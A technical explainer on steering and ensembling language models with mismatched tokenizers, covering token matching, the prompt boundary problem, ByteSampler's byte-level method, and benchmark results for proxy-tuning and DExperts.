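Vocabularies from different developers often have little in common. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of open models, has an overlap of 33% with Llama 3, 28% with Llama 2, 27% with Qwen2 and 6% with Gemma.

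Matching tokens by spelling doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two models both give the word "cat" a probability of 0.9, but the first has a single token for it and the second splits it into "c" and "at". For the next token, the first model gives "cat" 0.9 and "c" almost 0, while the second gives "c" 0.9 and has no entry for "cat". Multiplying these probabilities token by token eliminates the word, even though both models give it a high probability.

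The token "c" also means something different in each model. In the first model, it means a "c" that does not begin "cat" or any other longer token. If this model were the anti-expert, DExperts would divide by its tiny probability for "c" and strongly promote that token, even though the anti-expert gives "cat" a very high probability.

### Approximate matching

One remedy is to translate each token into the other vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) does this to restore refusals of harmful requests in models that lost them through specialised fine-tuning. Its reference model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each of the first few steps, the program converts the reference model's 50 most likely tokens to text and splits each one with the base model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the program averages the two models' probabilities for it. By default, it discards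 any token that splits into several, as about 12% do when the two models come from different families.

With six steered tokens and a judge model choosing among three drafts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, up from 17.5%. But starting every reply with a fixed opening raised the refusal rate to 97.7%, and about the same share of harmless requests in another test were wrongly refused (23.7% against 22.3%). The result is therefore little evidence of how well the translation would work for subtler attributes or longer texts. The translation also limits the choice to tokens that are likely under the reference model, whereas DExperts limits it to tokens that are likely under the base model.

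Other methods match tokens by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that this also maps tokens only approximately.

A union vocabulary contains every token in either model's vocabulary, and each model gives the tokens it lacks a probability of zero. This can work when a program averages the models' probabilities, but multiplying them excludes any token that one model lacks. If an anti-expert lacks a token, the formula divides by zero.

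Methods that use a shared embedding space match tokens by the similarity of the vectors that represent them inside the models. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) notes that this seems to work well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee. Such matching might be a poor choice for steering sentiment, because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar vectors. A loose match could therefore blur the difference that the reference models are supposed to supply.

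Even averaging distorts the result if the tokens don't line up. In the "cat" example, the average gives "cat" and "c" 0.45 each, so the combined distribution looks uncertain even though both models are nearly certain. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes this flattening and tries to correct it by moving probability from longer tokens to a shorter token that they all start with.

### The prompt boundary problem

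An exact method needs a unit that all the models share. The obvious choice is the byte, the unit in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. If every model gave a list of probabilities for the next byte, entry i would refer to the same byte value in every list.

A simple way to compute these probabilities is to tokenize the text so far, run the model and, for each byte, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with it. This fails when the text ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* calls this the prompt boundary problem and gives the example prompt "Hello wor", for which OLMo 2 1B assigns the continuation "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. If the prompt is just "Hello", the model assigns " world" a probability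 of 0.03, about 60 times as much, even though the shorter prompt contains less information.

The tokenizer always turns " world" into a single token, so the model has never seen " wor" followed by "ld" in training and has learned that other text follows " wor". The same effect can produce wrong arithmetic. In *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025) give Llama 3 the text "111+11=12". The correct next digit is 2, but the model will never write it, because "122" is a single token in its vocabulary.

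Users can often avoid the problem by ending a prompt after a complete word, but steering across tokenizers runs into it constantly. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "algorithm", which one tokenizer splits into "al", "go" and "rithm" and another into "alg" and "orithm". If the base model has just written "al", a reference model with the second tokenizer has to continue from the middle of a token.

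In a test on English documents cut off at random points, OLMo 2 1B predicted the next character correctly 29.5% of the time when the program tokenized the text as it stood. Token healing, a common fix that removes the last token and lets the model write it again, raised this to 71.6%. ByteSampler, an exact method from the same paper as the test, reached 81.6%.

### How ByteSampler works

ByteSampler converts a model with a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer into one that predicts bytes, without training. BPE starts with single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list, so a given text always produces the same tokens. A token sequence is valid if the tokenizer would produce it from the text it spells. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tokenizer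 whose vocabulary contains "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat" and which always takes the longest match. It turns "catt" into "cat" and "t", so the sequence "c", "at", "t" is invalid even though it spells the same string.

To write one byte with several models, the program goes through five steps:

1. For each model, it lists every valid token sequence that covers the text so far. The sequence has to spell out the whole text, and only its last token may run past the end.
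2. It multiplies the token probabilities along each sequence, adds up the results for sequences with the same next byte, and rescales the sums to add up to one.
3. It combines the models' next-byte probabilities, for instance with the DExperts formula.
4. It chooses a byte and appends it to the text.
5. It updates each model's list. Sequences that don't match the new byte drop out, and the program extends those that have run out of text with every token that can validly follow.

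Suppose that a text starts with "ca" and that only four sequences cover it. With made-up probabilities, the second step looks like this:

| Token sequence | Probability | Next byte | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.40 | t | 0.57 |
| "car" | 0.20 | r | 0.29 |
| "ca", "n" | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 | n | 0.11 |
| "ca", "b" | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | b | 0.03 |

Running the model on the token "ca" alone would give "n" a probability of 0.8, "b" 0.2 and "t" 0, because "ca" followed by "t" is invalid. Listing all the coverings restores the probabilities of "cat" and "car".

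*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which uses large models to train smaller ones that work directly with bytes, describes a simpler conversion that considers only part of the list. It is exact for the first byte of a token but approximate for the rest. After "is" in "tiramisu", it keeps the tokens "isu" and "isk" but drops "is", which had a probability of 0.125. It therefore misses the possibility that "is" was a complete token and a new one starts with "u". Dropping "is" saves computation in training, but ByteSampler keeps it along with the longer tokens.

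The list of sequences could grow exponentially with the length of the text. ByteSampler keeps it small by storing the sequences as a tree and removing invalid ones. Where a BPE token ends depends on only a limited number of the bytes after it, so all but the last few bytes of the text have just one valid tokenization. The tokens for those earlier bytes form a shared trunk, and the tree branches only at the end. Checking validity is also quick, because a BPE sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is valid.

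### Exactness and cost

Phan and colleagues published an exact method in 2024. They proved that the probability of a text's beginning equals the sum of the probabilities of all valid token sequences that cover it, the principle ByteSampler also relies on. Their algorithm searches for these sequences from the end of the text. Once it has picked a possible last token, everything before that token has only one valid tokenization.

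Both methods are exact except for the small amount of probability that real models give to invalid sequences. ByteSampler requires every token that covers the text to be valid in its place. Phan and colleagues' method doesn't check whether the last token can follow the one before it, so it has more sequences to evaluate.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* compares the average number of tokens the model had to process per passage, using 10,000 passages of 100 characters. Ordinary tokenization required 23.51 tokens. ByteSampler required 24.24, an overhead of 0.72 tokens. Phan and colleagues' method had an overhead of 49.47 tokens, or 2.09 if the program stored and reused earlier results.

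This small overhead comes from handling the end of a prompt once. The program can then sample one of the covering sequences according to their probabilities and continue with ordinary tokens. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.84 seconds to write 512 bytes this way, compared with 2.85 seconds without ByteSampler.

Combining models with different tokenizers is much slower because the system has to merge their predictions at every byte. Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes one at a time, 4.8 times as long as generating them token by token. Tokens in the prompt averaged about five bytes, so almost all the slowdown comes from running the model once per byte instead of once per token. A DExperts-style system has to run three models for each byte.

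Phan and colleagues' method is even slower. It produced 13.8 bytes per second with Llama 2 7B, while ByteSampler produced 37.1 with OLMo 2 7B. The two models are similar in size and design, but the comparison is only approximate because no model works with both methods. Phan and colleagues also mention their program's notable memory use as a limitation.

### Averaging models byte by byte

Both papers first tested byte-level combination by averaging. For each benchmark, Phan and colleagues combined the two best of three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the combined models scored 65.4%, compared with 63.4% for the better model alone. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, they scored 55.8%, below the better model's 61.5%, because the other model scored only 39.0%.

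ByteSampler averaged the predictions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each and beat the best of them on five of seven tasks. Averaging can hide poor alignment between tokenizers because no single model can rule out a token. DExperts and proxy-tuning are a harder test because they depend on ratios of the models' probabilities.

### Steering Llama 3.1 with OLMo 2

ByteSampler passed this test with proxy-tuning. The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The expert was OLMo 2 1B Instruct and the anti-expert was OLMo 2 1B, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

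| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2: open-ended instructions, win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions, accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The most impressive result is on arithmetic, where the two models scored about the same on their own and the combination scored more than 20 points higher than either. The prompts included five worked examples, which already gave the untuned model a pattern to follow, so the gain probably doesn't come from format alone.

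Format probably explains more of the improvement on MMLU, where the prompts had no examples. The untuned model scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. But the steered model beat its expert by 24 points, so much of the knowledge in its answers must have come from Llama.

On open-ended instructions the steered model only matched its expert, so the larger model added nothing measurable. A chatbot for such requests could use the 1B expert alone, with a fraction of the compute. The paper says that the steered model consistently outperforms the expert, but it did so on only two of the three benchmarks. The paper also gives no scores for a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning the method achieves.

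### Normalising at every byte

A product of models that a program normalises at every byte is not the same as one that it normalises at every token. Suppose that two models share a tokenizer and choose among three words, each a single token:

| Word | First model | Second model | Product, normalised per token | Product, normalised per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
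| on | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| of | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

At the byte level, both models first give "i" and "o" 0.5 each, so the product is also split evenly between them. The models disagree about "on" and "of" only at the next byte. Normalising after each token causes the same distortion between tokens, and normalising after each byte also causes it within tokens.

In DExperts, a given α has the same total effect on a word before rescaling, whether the models use tokens or bytes. This follows from the chain rule, by which the expert-to-anti-expert ratios for a word's bytes multiply to the ratio for the whole word. The extra rescaling can still change the result, and a strength tuned on tokens may not be the best one for bytes. GeDi would need a larger adjustment because it divides by the length of the text. Text is about five times longer in bytes than in tokens, so the same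 ω would steer roughly a fifth as strongly.

Truncating to the most likely bytes is different from truncating to the most likely tokens, but ByteSampler can do either. To truncate tokens, it changes the probabilities in the tree before adding them up by byte, so DExperts could still remove the base model's unlikely tokens first. In a code-completion test with a single model, the choice made little difference. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 solved 80.0% of the problems when applied to bytes and 78.7% when applied to tokens.

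The string-level distribution is defined over complete texts, so it doesn't depend on whether text is generated in tokens or bytes. Chan and colleagues therefore run sequential Monte Carlo on bytes, which lets them combine models with different tokenizers. Generating text byte by byte is already slow, and sequential Monte Carlo makes it slower because it writes many drafts.

### Sharing longer pieces than bytes

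Chijiwa and colleagues reduce the number of steps by converting each model to the tokens in both vocabularies. Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B share 63,552 tokens. The program cuts tokens that only one model has into shared pieces, then adds up the probabilities of all the original sequences that begin with those pieces. The earlier method follows the same principle, with single bytes as the shared pieces.

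The calculation is exact in theory, but going through the whole vocabulary takes too long, so the program uses only the 300 most likely tokens at each step. The approximation seems harmless. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.3% with its own vocabulary and 71.2% when restricted to single bytes. By contrast, deleting all the longer tokens and rescaling the rest reduced its score to zero.

Chijiwa and colleagues then multiplied the two models' probabilities. In the table, "naive" means that the program deleted the tokens the models don't share. MATH has harder mathematics problems, ACP tests planning, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

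| | GSM8K | MATH | ACP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Product, union vocabulary | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Product, common vocabulary, naive | 24.9 | 21.7 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| Product, bytes | 82.5 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Product, common vocabulary | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |

The union vocabulary scores below both individual models on every benchmark here, although earlier work had found that it beat other approximate methods. This is what one would expect if zero probabilities from one model keep ruling out tokens that the other needs. The exact methods improve on both models in mathematics but not in planning or on MMLU-Pro, so correct alignment doesn't guarantee that combining two models helps.

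The common vocabulary does about as well as bytes, and Chijiwa and colleagues found it faster. They did not test an anti-expert or proxy-tuning. The limit of 300 tokens might matter more in those cases, because when the conversion underestimates the anti-expert's probability for a token, the combined model becomes more likely to generate that token.

Phan, Khisti and Ullrich convert predictions between any two BPE vocabularies. In principle, this could translate the reference models' predictions into the base model's tokens, so that the base model could keep generating whole tokens. Their exact algorithm requires a lot of computation, and they also offer a faster approximation. They developed both for training small models on the predictions of large ones, where the program can score existing text instead of comparing every possible next token while generating text.

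### Remaining limits

ByteSampler's 2026 revision supports the type of BPE tokenizer used by Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo, Phi and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. It does not support Llama 1 and 2 or Mistral 7B, whose tokenizers come from a program called SentencePiece, nor does it support Gemma or Kimi K2. Other kinds of tokenizer, such as Unigram and WordPiece, would need a different algorithm, because in those, checking neighbouring pairs of tokens does not establish that a sequence is valid.

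Phan and colleagues' method assumes that the beginning of a valid token sequence is always valid, so it covers SentencePiece models but not the newer type. OLMo 2's tokenizer, for example, breaks this assumption because it merges two spaces into one token at the end of a text but keeps them separate if a digit follows. ByteSampler handles such cases by keeping both tokenizations until the next bytes determine which is correct. Since both methods produce next-byte probabilities, someone could use Phan and colleagues' method for a Llama 2 reference model and ByteSampler for a Llama 3 base model.

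*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, applied the older method's public code to a model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer. Evaluating 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a standard evaluation, and the code would have needed extensive changes to handle Chinese and Farsi.

The exact methods also ignore the probability that models assign to invalid sequences, because the number of such sequences grows exponentially with text length. The error appears small. Blocking invalid next tokens changed the loss per byte by about 0.0003 for OLMo 2 1B and 0.0002 for the 7B version. Researchers disagree about whether invalid sequences matter more in other settings.

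Special tokens, such as the marker for the end of a user's message, have to be matched separately because they have no spelling to compare. ByteSampler automatically matches the markers for the beginning and end of a text, but users have to match any others by hand.

The slow speed is harder to avoid, and for many purposes it isn't worth accepting. Toxicity and sentiment models take little compute to train, so it is usually easier to fine-tune a small model from the base model's family. If no such model exists, *TokAlign++* describes a way to replace a model's tokenizer, which worked better the more the old and new vocabularies overlapped. Byte-level steering makes the most sense when the reference models come from extensive training that the user can't repeat, as with the instruction-tuned OLMo 2.
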